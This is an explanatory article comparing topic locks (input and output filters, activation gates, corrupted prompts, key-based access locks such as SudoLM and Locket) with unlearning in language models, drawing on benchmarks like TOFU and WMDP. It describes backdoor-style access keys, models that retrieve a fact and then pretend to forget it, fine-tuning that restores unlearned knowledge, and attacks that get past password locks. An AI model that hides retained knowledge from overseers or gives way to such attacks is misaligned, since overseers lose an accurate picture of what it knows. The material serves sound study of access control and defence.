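# Locking a topic inside a language model instead of deleting the knowledge

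## Knowledge in the weights and two ways to close a topic

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Its *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. Developers sometimes want to make part of that knowledge inaccessible because it concerns a private person, reproduces a copyrighted book or could help someone do harm. The model has usually been trained by then, and retraining it without the unwanted text is too expensive to do on request.

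That leaves two broad remedies. The developer can keep the knowledge in the weights and withhold it from some or all users, which is called a *topic lock* here. A topic lock works through an *intercept*, a component that examines a request or an answer and blocks, alters or diverts it when it matches the topic. Or the developer can attempt *unlearning*, changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the chosen material. Both remedies have variants. Some locks open for authorised users, and some developers plan ahead by training the model so that restricted knowledge sits in parts they can switch off. Which remedy makes sense depends a good deal on how a model stores facts.

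### How a fact gets into the weights

A database stores a fact in a row, and deleting that row removes the fact for every query that relied on it. A language model has no equivalent of the row. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this process with invented facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. In the main runs, each fact appeared ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. The probability of the right words jumped after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text, but the gains accumulated. They were largest for the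 exact sentence from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest when the answer required combining several sentences.

Training stores a fact in the weights as a sum of small adjustments, each partly undone by later ones, and the rest of the training data adjusts the same weights. This is why the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes facts in a model as entangled and warns that removing one can disturb unrelated facts.

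An example helps explain how a model retrieves a fact. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each with the help of GPT-4, and trained models on them. One invented author is Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a Taiwanese writer of leadership books whose father is a civil engineer. Since she does not exist, a model that can name her father's profession must have learned it from this dataset.

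Suppose someone asks such a model what her father does. The software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, by blocking parts of it and measuring the effect. On their account, early MLP layers would add many associations to the vector at the end of the name, such as Taiwan, leadership and the father's trade. Information about the relation (father's profession) would then travel to the last position, where attention in the upper layers would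 use it to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

### Why there is no address to erase

Several later results count against the idea, suggested by this account, that a fact can be removed by finding and deleting the part of the early MLP layers that supplies it.

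Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to recall a fact. They fed all the other layers data about a different person or place and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. In two models of about 8 billion parameters, a single layer was usually not enough, and the average path had about six steps in one model and eight in the other. In over 80% of cases they also found a second path, longer and deeper, that produced the same fact. They do not know whether models use these backup paths in ordinary runs or whether the paths are left over from training. The distinction may not matter much for deletion, because a leftover path can still produce the fact.

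The format of the question also matters. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They found a separate small set of components for each format. In one model, switching off the set for one format cut accuracy on countries' official languages by 29% to 89% in that format and changed it by at most 8% in the others. A developer who removes a model's ability to answer an open question about a fact may therefore leave it able to answer a multiple-choice question about the same fact.

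A changed answer also doesn't prove that the fact is gone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to which layer to edit to change it. Its explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. The overridden information may still be in those layers.

Some evidence does suggest that knowledge has an address in the weights. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for single neurons tied to single people or places, which found them for 131 of 200 popular names in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing the signal of the "Obama" neuron cut a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The neuron looks very much like an address for a person rather than for a single fact, so anyone who suppresses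 it loses everything about Obama at once. The causal evidence was also weaker in the other six models and clearest for famous names, whereas people who want their details removed are more likely to be obscure. Researchers still disagree about which component stores facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a small artificial model the facts can sit in the vectors for the names themselves, with the MLP acting only as a selector.

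Even after a precise deletion, a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often work it out from related facts, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out.

### Where an intercept can stand

An intercept avoids these difficulties because it only needs to recognise the topic somewhere between the question and the answer, not find the fact. For the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, it can recognise the topic in three places.

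The provider can check the text of a question before the model runs. A simple input filter looks for the author's name, and a more elaborate one uses a second model to classify the question. If the filter flags a question, the provider can refuse it, rewrite it, or use a *fallback*, which passes it to a less capable model. The provider can also put an instruction before every question, telling the model to answer as though it had never heard of the author. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, compared such instructions and filters with unlearning by further training, and found them competitive on common benchmarks.

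*Inside the model.* While the layers process the question, they produce intermediate values called activations. A *gate* is an intercept that can examine or change these values during the run. One natural place for it would be the end of the author's name, where Geva and colleagues found that associations gather. The Obama experiment shows that acting at this point is feasible, since Yona and colleagues altered an activation while the model ran without changing its weights. Some methods called unlearning are closer to gating than to deletion. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that freezes all the original weights and trains an additional layer to suppress the unwanted material, so removing that layer restores the original model.

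*After the model.* An output filter waits for a draft answer and checks that. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, built one that keeps a list of locked facts, retrieves those most similar to the question and draft, and computes two numbers, z_leak and z_noleak, for and against the view that the draft reveals one of them. It rewrites the draft when

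σ(z_leak − z_noleak) > τ

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The attraction of checking late is that a question can point to the author without naming her. A filter on names then has nothing to match, but the draft still contains the words "civil engineer". The price is that the model has to write the draft before anyone can check it.

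### What counts as unlearning

Researchers use the word unlearning for aims that differ considerably in strictness. All of them start from a *forget set*, the material the model should no longer reveal, and a *retain set*, the material it should still handle well. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) describes a common and fairly loose aim, which is that relevant prompts should no longer extract the fact while the rest of the model's knowledge survives. This aim concerns only behaviour, so a good enough intercept could achieve it, and Kim and colleagues do call their output filter an unlearning method.

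The strict form, exact unlearning, concerns the model itself. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, D∖F for what remains after taking F out, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models, and P(A(D)) denotes the probability distribution over them. In the notation of *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023), exact unlearning requires

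P( U(D, F, A(D)) ) = P( A(D∖F) )

The unlearned model must be statistically indistinguishable from one that the developer retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch meets this requirement by definition. A method called SISA takes less compute. It splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. According to *SoK* (2026), using more shards reduces the compute needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain.

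A slightly weaker condition, certified removal, allows a small gap. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains it as a likelihood ratio that stays close to one. For every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model in T) / P(retrained model in T) ≤ e^ε

and the smaller ε is, the closer this comes to the exact form.

An intercept never meets the strict definition because it doesn't change the weights, which were trained on all of D, including the forget set. Thaker and colleagues concede this about their own filters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of data on the parameters, from suppression of outputs, and attributes much confusion in policy to treating the two as interchangeable.

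However, the strict definition concerns training data rather than topics. If the father's profession also appears in a document outside the forget set, or follows from other facts, a retrained model may still output it even though the deletion was exact. Exact deletion is also hard to verify. Different datasets can in principle lead to the same weights, so the weights alone are not proof of what the model was trained on. Maini and colleagues settled for a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that was never trained on the forget set. None of the four methods they tried unlearned effectively.

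### Who is asking

Whether unchanged weights matter depends on who is using the model. An ordinary user sends a question in plain words through the provider's website or programming interface and accepts the response. Thaker and colleagues assume such a user, who is curious about the locked topic but makes no effort to defeat the lock. An intercept can stop this user at any of the three points.

Technically, the same applies to a user who deliberately rewords a question. Each new version still passes through the intercept, but the intercept can affect this user only if it detects the topic in the new wording.

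Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on their own examples. If the provider still hosts the fine-tuned model, filters before and after the model still apply. A gate is less reliable, since fine-tuning can shift the activations it depends on. Deletion is not clearly safer. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), light fine-tuning often restores "forgotten" knowledge, the weakness that relearning tests are designed to detect.

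Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machine without the provider's filters, and can skip a gate because it is extra code, so no such intercept can restrain them. Deleting the knowledge might, if it was done before the weights were released. Thaker and colleagues observe that unlearning may be moot once an earlier copy of the weights is in circulation.

### Two ways for an intercept to be wrong

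For the askers whom an intercept can reach, its value depends on how often it errs. A *missed match* is a question on the locked topic that it lets through, and a *false positive* is a permitted question that it stops. The corresponding rates are

missed-match rate = missed matches / all questions on the locked topic

false-positive rate = false positives / all permitted questions

Most intercepts give each question or draft a score s and stop it when s exceeds a threshold τ. The missed-match rate is the probability that s ≤ τ for a question on the locked topic, and the false-positive rate is the probability that s > τ for a permitted one. Lowering the threshold also stops questions whose scores lie between the new value and the old one. These include roundabout questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, so the missed-match rate falls, and permitted questions about Taiwanese engineers, so the false-positive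 rate rises. Raising the threshold does the reverse. To lower both rates at once, the operator needs a score that separates the two groups better.

Scorers can differ greatly. With ten of the invented authors locked, Thaker and colleagues tried a small Llama 2 model as the output filter. It stopped 99.5% of questions about those authors, but only 9.9% of the permitted questions still got a correct answer. GPT-4 in the same role stopped 97.5%, and 99.6% of the permitted questions got a correct answer.

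The two rates have different denominators, and for most locked topics the second denominator is far larger. If one question in 10,000 concerns the topic and both rates are 1%, then out of a million questions the intercept correctly stops 99 and wrongly stops about 10,000.

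## The case for intercepting questions and leaving the model unchanged

If an intercept stops far more permitted questions than locked ones, the provider can fix it without changing the model, by moving the threshold, taking a name off the list or switching the intercept off. Correcting a change to the weights requires either another round of training or going back to an old copy.

Besides ease of repair, the main argument for interception is that most people who use a commercial model see only its answers. If a locked topic never appears in the answers, these users are in the same position as if the model had never learned it, and changing the weights would add expense without adding protection. Thaker and colleagues were the first to make this argument systematically. They argue that when someone's data is withdrawn, unlearning matters only while the weights stay private, and outsiders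 can then examine only the answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, add that speed matters because a busy service can keep repeating a leak until it is repaired.

Thaker and colleagues tried simple intercepts on three unlearning benchmarks that other researchers had built. They assumed that users are curious but not evasive, and the argument depends on that assumption.

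### An instruction to forget Harry Potter

The oldest of the three comes from *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. The obvious method, penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word in the books, goes wrong because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. In a sentence where Harry introduces himself, the penalty would mainly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is".

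Eldan and Russinovich instead estimated, for each word in the books, what a model unfamiliar with them would have predicted. They trained a second copy of the model further on the books and marked down the words whose scores had risen:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v lists a score for every possible next word, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers also swapped about 1,500 names and expressions for generic ones (Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball") and recorded how the original model continued the altered text. Fine-tuning on the resulting predictions took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's original training.

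To test the result, they gave the model 300 prompts related to the books and had GPT-4 grade the replies for familiarity, with details unique to the books counting five times as much as typical themes such as wizards. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 steps of fine-tuning and to 0.007 after 120. Scores on general tests fell only slightly. A few leaks remained. For example, the model still included Hogwarts when asked to list fictional schools.

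Thaker and colleagues replaced this procedure with a short instruction before every question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books and not to mention the instruction. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning worked better. Llama-2-13B with the instruction beat Llama-2-7B after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 with the instruction beat every Llama model in the comparison, including the fine-tuned ones. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models of different sizes is not quite fair, but it makes sense that larger models did better, since the method relies entirely on the model's ability to follow an instruction. When a question described a potion that lets the drinker take on another person's appearance, Llama-2-7B claimed never to have heard of it and then named Polyjuice Potion.

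The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's scores on two tests unrelated to Harry Potter. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a passage, its score fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the roughly 0.25 expected from random guessing. On ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 0.744 to 0.639. Scores on two other unrelated tests changed little. The scores fell because the instruction preceded every question, whatever its subject, which is a good reason to prefer an intercept that acts only when it finds a match.

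### Filtering a list of invented authors

The second benchmark is TOFU, which covers 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues modelled them on private individuals who appear in a single article, reasoning that such people are more likely than celebrities to want their details removed. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

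Here the instruction did not change the model's answers. Thaker and colleagues therefore put a filter after the model and compared four versions of it, with 2, 10 or 20 authors locked. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of questions about locked authors that the filter stopped, and the second is the percentage of other questions that still received a correct answer.

| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
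|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the list of names | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, given the list of names | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classification layer | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Keyword search for the names | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

Even with only two names on the list, the small model lost a quarter of the permitted answers, and it did far worse with longer lists. Thaker and colleagues do not know whether the length of the list or the particular names caused the decline. Training one extra layer to classify the text, with the rest of the model frozen, largely solved the problem and needed only a single GPU. That matters for an organisation such as a hospital, which could not send patients' details to GPT-4 for checking. GPT-4 may have had an advantage in this test because it had written the invented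 biographies.

The keyword search does surprisingly well in the table because of how the questions were written. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in each question. Nearly every question therefore names exactly one author, and a string search can separate the locked questions from the permitted ones without understanding them. Real users may not include the name. Thaker and colleagues treat the result as a warning about the benchmark and do not recommend keyword search as a general method.

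One of TOFU's own measures also broke down under the keyword filter. The truth ratio compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers:

R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a correct paraphrase

A high ratio is supposed to indicate forgetting. Most of the correct paraphrases contain the author's name, so the filter blocks them and their probability becomes zero. The ratio is then undefined even for this simple intercept, which makes it hard to use for comparing interception with unlearning.

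### Hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice form

The third benchmark is harder because it covers a field of knowledge, which no list of names can define. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that precedes or borders on that material. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. It should also keep its scores on MMLU, a broad collection of academic exam questions.

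Li and colleagues built the benchmark because they distrusted refusals. They argue that a user who tricks a model out of refusing can extract whatever knowledge it contains, whereas a model that has unlearned the material cannot provide it. Their unlearning method is now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), although one edition of their paper calls it CUT. It trains the model further on hazardous and harmless text. On the hazardous text, it pushes the model's activations away from their usual values in a chosen direction. On the harmless text, it penalises any departure from the original model's activations. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists the computation needed to process both sets of text among RMU's drawbacks.

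An output filter of the kind that worked on TOFU is useless here because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which doesn't indicate the question's subject. (An output filter that also reads the question, like that of Kim and colleagues, would have more information.) Thaker and colleagues instead filtered the questions in two steps. Llama-2-7B first checked whether a question concerned topics such as biology or computer science, and if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question concerned those topics but didn't suit such an exam, the main model received an instruction to give a random incorrect answer. Without the first step, questions about unrelated subjects would also have failed the exam test and received wrong answers.

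The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Lower scores are better in the first three columns and higher scores in the last two.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Instruction before every question | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Two-step filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
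| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |

RMU contained dangerous biology knowledge better than the filter did, removing about 84% of the model's margin over random guessing, compared with about 42%. But RMU had no effect on chemistry, and it lowered the model's score on MMLU virology, a set of ordinary exam questions, almost to the level of guessing. The filter left most of that score intact.

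The trained classifier seems to combine the advantages of both, with a biology score close to RMU's and little damage to virology. This result needs some caution because Thaker and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the test questions and measured it on the other half, so it had already seen hundreds of questions in the same style. They did this after a classifier trained on the scientific articles that accompany the benchmark did no better than chance. They argue that the setup is realistic because a provider can keep training its classifier on the questions that users send, but they are also wary of the result.

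### Corrupting the question instead of refusing it

Once an intercept catches a question, the provider must decide what the user sees. Thaker and colleagues regard a plain refusal as an advantage of intercepts, because in their experiments fine-tuned models were more likely to invent an answer. Eldan and Russinovich's model, for example, described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. Liu and colleagues instead want the answers to resemble those of a model that never trained on the material, and such a model would rarely give a stock refusal.

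Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO) uses a classifier to detect questions about the locked topic, then passes them to the main model in corrupted form. The classifier, a small separate model, estimates the probability that a question concerns the topic. If the probability is below a threshold τ, the question proceeds as usual. If it is at or above τ, the software corrupts the question's embeddings, the vectors in which tokens enter the model, before the first layer runs, for instance with random noise. Changing a single number in each token's vector is enough. The main model then answers the garbled question, and its weights stay unchanged.

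The strength of the corruption, σ, needs tuning. Let d(σ) be the average gap between the model's scores under corruption and the scores expected of a model that never saw the material, which for multiple-choice questions means random guessing. The tuning procedure tries a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker corruption and moves towards whichever gives the smaller gap:

σ_new = σ − η · [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

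Here μ is the size of the trial change and η controls the size of the step. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it avoids the compute-intensive gradient calculations of fine-tuning. For the hazardous-knowledge tests, Liu and colleagues tuned σ on one model, Zephyr-7B, using 100 synthetic questions. They then applied the same value to 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

On Zephyr-7B, ECO lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.2% to 24.7% and left the overall MMLU score at 58.9%. RMU lowered the biology score to 29.7%, with an MMLU score of 57.5%. The difference was larger when the locked and permitted topics were closely related. When law was locked and jurisprudence was permitted, RMU cut the jurisprudence score from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left it unchanged. ECO only affects questions that its classifier flags, so it is as precise as that classifier.

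How the classifier was trained therefore matters a great deal. For TOFU, Liu and colleagues trained it on the complete forget set, so its near-perfect result there is weak evidence of how it would handle questions in new wording. The WMDP result is better evidence, because that classifier was trained on synthetic questions and tested on the real ones. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) later reported much weaker results for ECO on TOFU, using newer Llama models and different measures. ECO's forgetting score, where higher is better, was 0.22 on a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.08 on an 8-billion-parameter one. That paper promotes a competing method, but the discrepancy suggests that ECO's success on TOFU depends heavily on how forgetting is measured.

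### Training a model to withhold on instruction

Both ECO and the filters rely on a component outside the main model to recognise the topic. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained the model to do this itself. Their method, in-context knowledge unlearning, changes the weights only once. After that, an operator can lock a new item by placing it between two special markers in the prompt and unlock it by leaving it out.

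Suppose the prompt marks the word "Paris" and the user asks where the Eiffel Tower is. The model should reply "forgot". If the prompt marks "Japan" instead, the same question should get its normal answer. Takashiro and colleagues trained the model on both cases with the loss

L = −Σ log P("forgot" | u, q) − Σ log P(r | u, q)

where u is the marked item, q the question and r the correct answer. The first sum covers questions whose answer is the marked item and the second covers the rest. Minimising L makes "forgot" more probable in one case and the correct answer more probable in the other.

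On questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B withheld 85% of the items it should have withheld and answered 80% of the permitted questions correctly. On general-knowledge questions, which differed from its training material, it withheld 92.3% but answered only 42.7% of the permitted ones correctly. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern on general knowledge, withholding 46.2% and answering 74.4% of the permitted questions correctly. The scores for real authors are all multiples of five, so the test sets were probably very small. However, the items marked in the tests had not appeared between the markers during training, so the models had to use the prompt rather than a memorised list.

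Takashiro and colleagues then examined the model's activations with the logit lens. This technique takes the activations after any layer and converts them into word probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer, to show which word it would produce if it stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" was already readable near the end of the prompt, regardless of which word the markers enclosed. "Forgot" appeared only in the final layer, at the last token. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget". Their broader measure, which tracks how consistently the right answer is the top word across layers, gave fairly low values, so the answer was not equally visible everywhere, but it was visible often enough to show that the models were suppressing knowledge they had retrieved.

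### Hidden or forgotten

The finding doesn't weaken the argument from access, because a user who sees only "forgot" cannot look at the layers. But it does illustrate the main objection to comparing intercepts with unlearning on these benchmarks. All three score the model's answers, and a model that withholds a fact can get the same score as one that lacks it. When an intercept scores as well as unlearning, that may only mean the test doesn't measure forgetting. Maini and colleagues had already raised this problem with TOFU, asking how anyone could know that information about a person is gone from a model that always declines to discuss them.

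Thaker and colleagues largely accept the objection, but they argue that if researchers have good reasons to prefer changed weights, the benchmarks should measure properties of the weights. They concede that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a model that never trained on the forget set. But an ordinary user doesn't have that model to compare with, so the test can reject a method that works well in practice. They also point out that fine-tuning has not proved harder to undo than filtering, since other researchers had already extracted Harry Potter material from Eldan and Russinovich's model. They present intercepts only as a baseline that any unlearning method should beat, and as a possible stopgap while a provider prepares to fine-tune.

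This is a good reply to anyone who cites benchmark scores as proof of deletion, but a weaker one to Li and colleagues, who worry about what a model can reveal after someone gets past its safeguards. Thaker and colleagues did not test users who try to do that, so their experiments cannot show how much more a model would reveal if its questions were intercepted than if it had been unlearned. Unlearning may not have the advantage, though, because *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that further training quickly reverses the effect of RMU, an unlearning method.

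## The case for a lock that opens for authorised users

The methods described so far withhold a topic from everyone, including people with a right to it. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who asks about a prescription drug and gets a refusal meant for people who might misuse it. A virologist has the same problem, because a question's wording rarely shows who is asking or why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers refuse doubtful requests by default and unlock whole categories for users who prove their credentials. The model would then answer a question about viral surface proteins only if the user held the required biosafety certification. Companies face a milder version of the problem, since the same question about a project may call for a full answer to the legal department and a partial one to sales.

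Deletion serves authorised users worse than refusal does. A provider can lift a refusal for one account, but once it has deleted knowledge from a model, it needs a second, intact model for the users entitled to that knowledge. It then has to maintain and run both, and more if there are several classes of user. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes separate deployments of this kind as existing practice, citing the programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI give selected users access to restricted abilities. The alternative is a single set of weights with a lock that opens for authorised users.

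The simplest such lock is a password rule in the system prompt, the instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. This lock can fail even when nobody attacks it. In one example from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), GPT-4o refused a user who gave the right passphrase, even though its instructions contained the secret, the passphrase and worked examples. Training the rule into the model's weights may be more dependable.

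### How SudoLM ties knowledge to a key

SudoLM divides a model's parametric knowledge into public knowledge, open to everyone, and privileged knowledge, open only to users with a key. The key is ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. It reads like fragments of several languages run together, so it is unlikely to turn up in an ordinary question. Authorised users put the key in the system prompt. When Liu and colleagues put it in the user's message instead, the fine-tuned model tried to translate it.

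In security terms, the key is a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that switches a model to different behaviour. Attackers plant backdoors by tampering with training data, and here the owner plants one in their own model the same way.

The training data contain each privileged question in two versions, one with the key and one without. One of the medical questions comes from a patient whose teeth feel rough after whitening. A detailed reply is labelled as preferred and a refusal as rejected when the key is present, and the labels are swapped when it is absent. For public questions, a helpful answer is always preferred to a refusal.

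Liu and colleagues then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, compared with a frozen copy of the model. For a privileged question x with the key λ, the loss is

L_priv = −log σ( β log [f(y_w | λ, x) / f_ref(y_w | λ, x)] − β log [f(y_l | λ, x) / f_ref(y_l | λ, x)] )

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, f the model in training, f_ref the frozen copy and β a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The loss falls as the model moves towards the detailed reply and away from the refusal. For the version without the key, λ drops out and the two responses swap places. Public questions have a loss L_pub of the same form, also without λ, and training minimises the sum L_priv + L_pub. Since both versions of a privileged question are otherwise identical,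 only the key can tell the model which response to give.

### Two tests of the key

In the first test, Liu and colleagues locked a whole field, medicine. They took about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum, trained on 80% of them and held out the rest. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions unrelated to medicine to serve as public ones. In the second test, the researchers locked a list chosen by the owner. They trained models to memorise all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then locked 20 of them.

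The published results include accuracy, precision and recall, but not the missed-match rate, which is the share of locked questions that a model answers without the key. This rate matters most for a lock, and it can be calculated from the published figures. In the second test, the models should have refused 400 questions and answered 4,000, so a model that answered everything would have scored 90.9% for accuracy. The table gives each model's reported accuracy and missed-match rate, both in per cent.

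| Model | Medical accuracy | Medical questions answered without key | Invented-author accuracy | Locked-author questions answered without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.7 | 0.8 | 96.1 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100 | 0 | 98.1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8 | 0.5 | 94.8 | 11 |

SudoLM controlled access to medical knowledge almost perfectly. It did much worse on the list of authors, where two of the three models answered more than a tenth of the questions they should have refused. The author list is probably harder to learn because locked authors differ from unlocked ones only in name and biography, whereas medical questions differ from other questions in vocabulary and subject.

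The lock did little harm to general ability. Llama-3-8B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 65.2% to 63.9% after medical training with the lock, compared with 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. When given the key, the locked model produced medical answers that GPT-4 graded at 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues tested robustness with random wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length. The models refused every privileged question, but there are so many possible keys that blind guessing was never a serious threat. The researchers didn't try keys with one or two wrong tokens, or prompts designed to draw out an answer without any key. *sudoLLM* (2025), a similarly named method that trains a model to treat users differently according to their role, was tested against such prompts on medical dialogues. The training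 lowered the prompts' success rate, but a strengthened attack still obtained answers for a user who should have been refused.

### Whether a filter would do the same job

A provider could instead leave the model unchanged and filter its answers for everyone except doctors. Liu and colleagues object that an ordinary model has no information about the user's access rights, so each answer may mix public and privileged knowledge. A filter that passes or blocks whole answers would then refuse unauthorised users too often, even when public knowledge was enough to answer their questions.

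The SudoLM paper reports no experiment with a filter, and all its test questions were either wholly privileged or wholly public, so it has no results for either approach on the mixed questions that motivate its argument. SudoLM itself gave no partial answers in these tests. Without the key, it refused the question about rough teeth outright, although a careful reply could have relied on common knowledge. The objection to filters holds for a crude one, but is much weaker against a filter that rewrites the draft, such as Kim and colleagues' filter, which could remove the privileged part and keep the rest.

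In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) make a different objection, that a provider with many locked features would need a classifier for every combination of them. This seems mistaken, because the provider could train one classifier per topic and run only those for topics the user hasn't unlocked. Running several classifiers would take more compute and their false positives would add up, but the number to train would grow only in proportion to the number of topics.

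### Checking the account instead of a password

Locket, the method that He and colleagues propose, uses one component per feature. They designed it for a chatbot whose customers pay separately for features such as mathematics or database queries. The provider already knows who has logged in, so its service looks up which features the customer has paid for and locks the others, without ever giving the customer a secret.

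Each lock is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the service adds to a frozen base model. He and colleagues train it on questions that use the feature, with a fixed refusal as the preferred response. During training, they also search for the small change to the model's activations that would most easily produce a real answer, and train the adapter to refuse despite that change. A second term in the loss keeps answers to general questions close to the original model's.

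Combining adapters caused trouble at first. Simply adding them together strengthened the tendency to refuse so much that the model answered everything with repeated apologies. He and colleagues therefore cap the strength of the combined adapter in each layer. If ΔW_i is the weight change for lock i and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, the cap and the rescaled sum are

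C = τ · max_i ‖ΔW_i‖

ΔW = (Σ ΔW_i) · min(1, C / ‖Σ ΔW_i‖)

with τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 the combined adapter can be as strong as the strongest single one but no stronger.

The models scored zero on every locked feature when up to four were locked, and He and colleagues reported a loss of no more than 7% on unlocked features. Four published attack methods got past Locket in at most 5% of attempts, but they got past a password lock in 12% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model, feature and method.

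That comparison does not settle how SudoLM would fare, because the password lock was He and colleagues' own version of earlier methods and damaged the model far more than SudoLM's training did. Locking mathematics in Llama-3-8B cut the MMLU score from 67% to 6%. The comparison still shows that a model can learn to require a password and yet be easily prompted to answer without it. SudoLM's tests with random keys would not have revealed this weakness.

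Locket worked less well as the number of locks grew. With six features locked, the model still answered 12% of history questions correctly, compared with 54% before locking. With seven locked, its score on philosophy, the only one of the eight left unlocked, fell from 49% to 34%. Several of these subjects came from the same exam collection, and He and colleagues list interference between overlapping features as a limitation. They also expect stronger attacks to appear. In normal use, Locket adds only about one second, to attach an adapter when a customer logs in.

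### Steering an answer towards what a user may see

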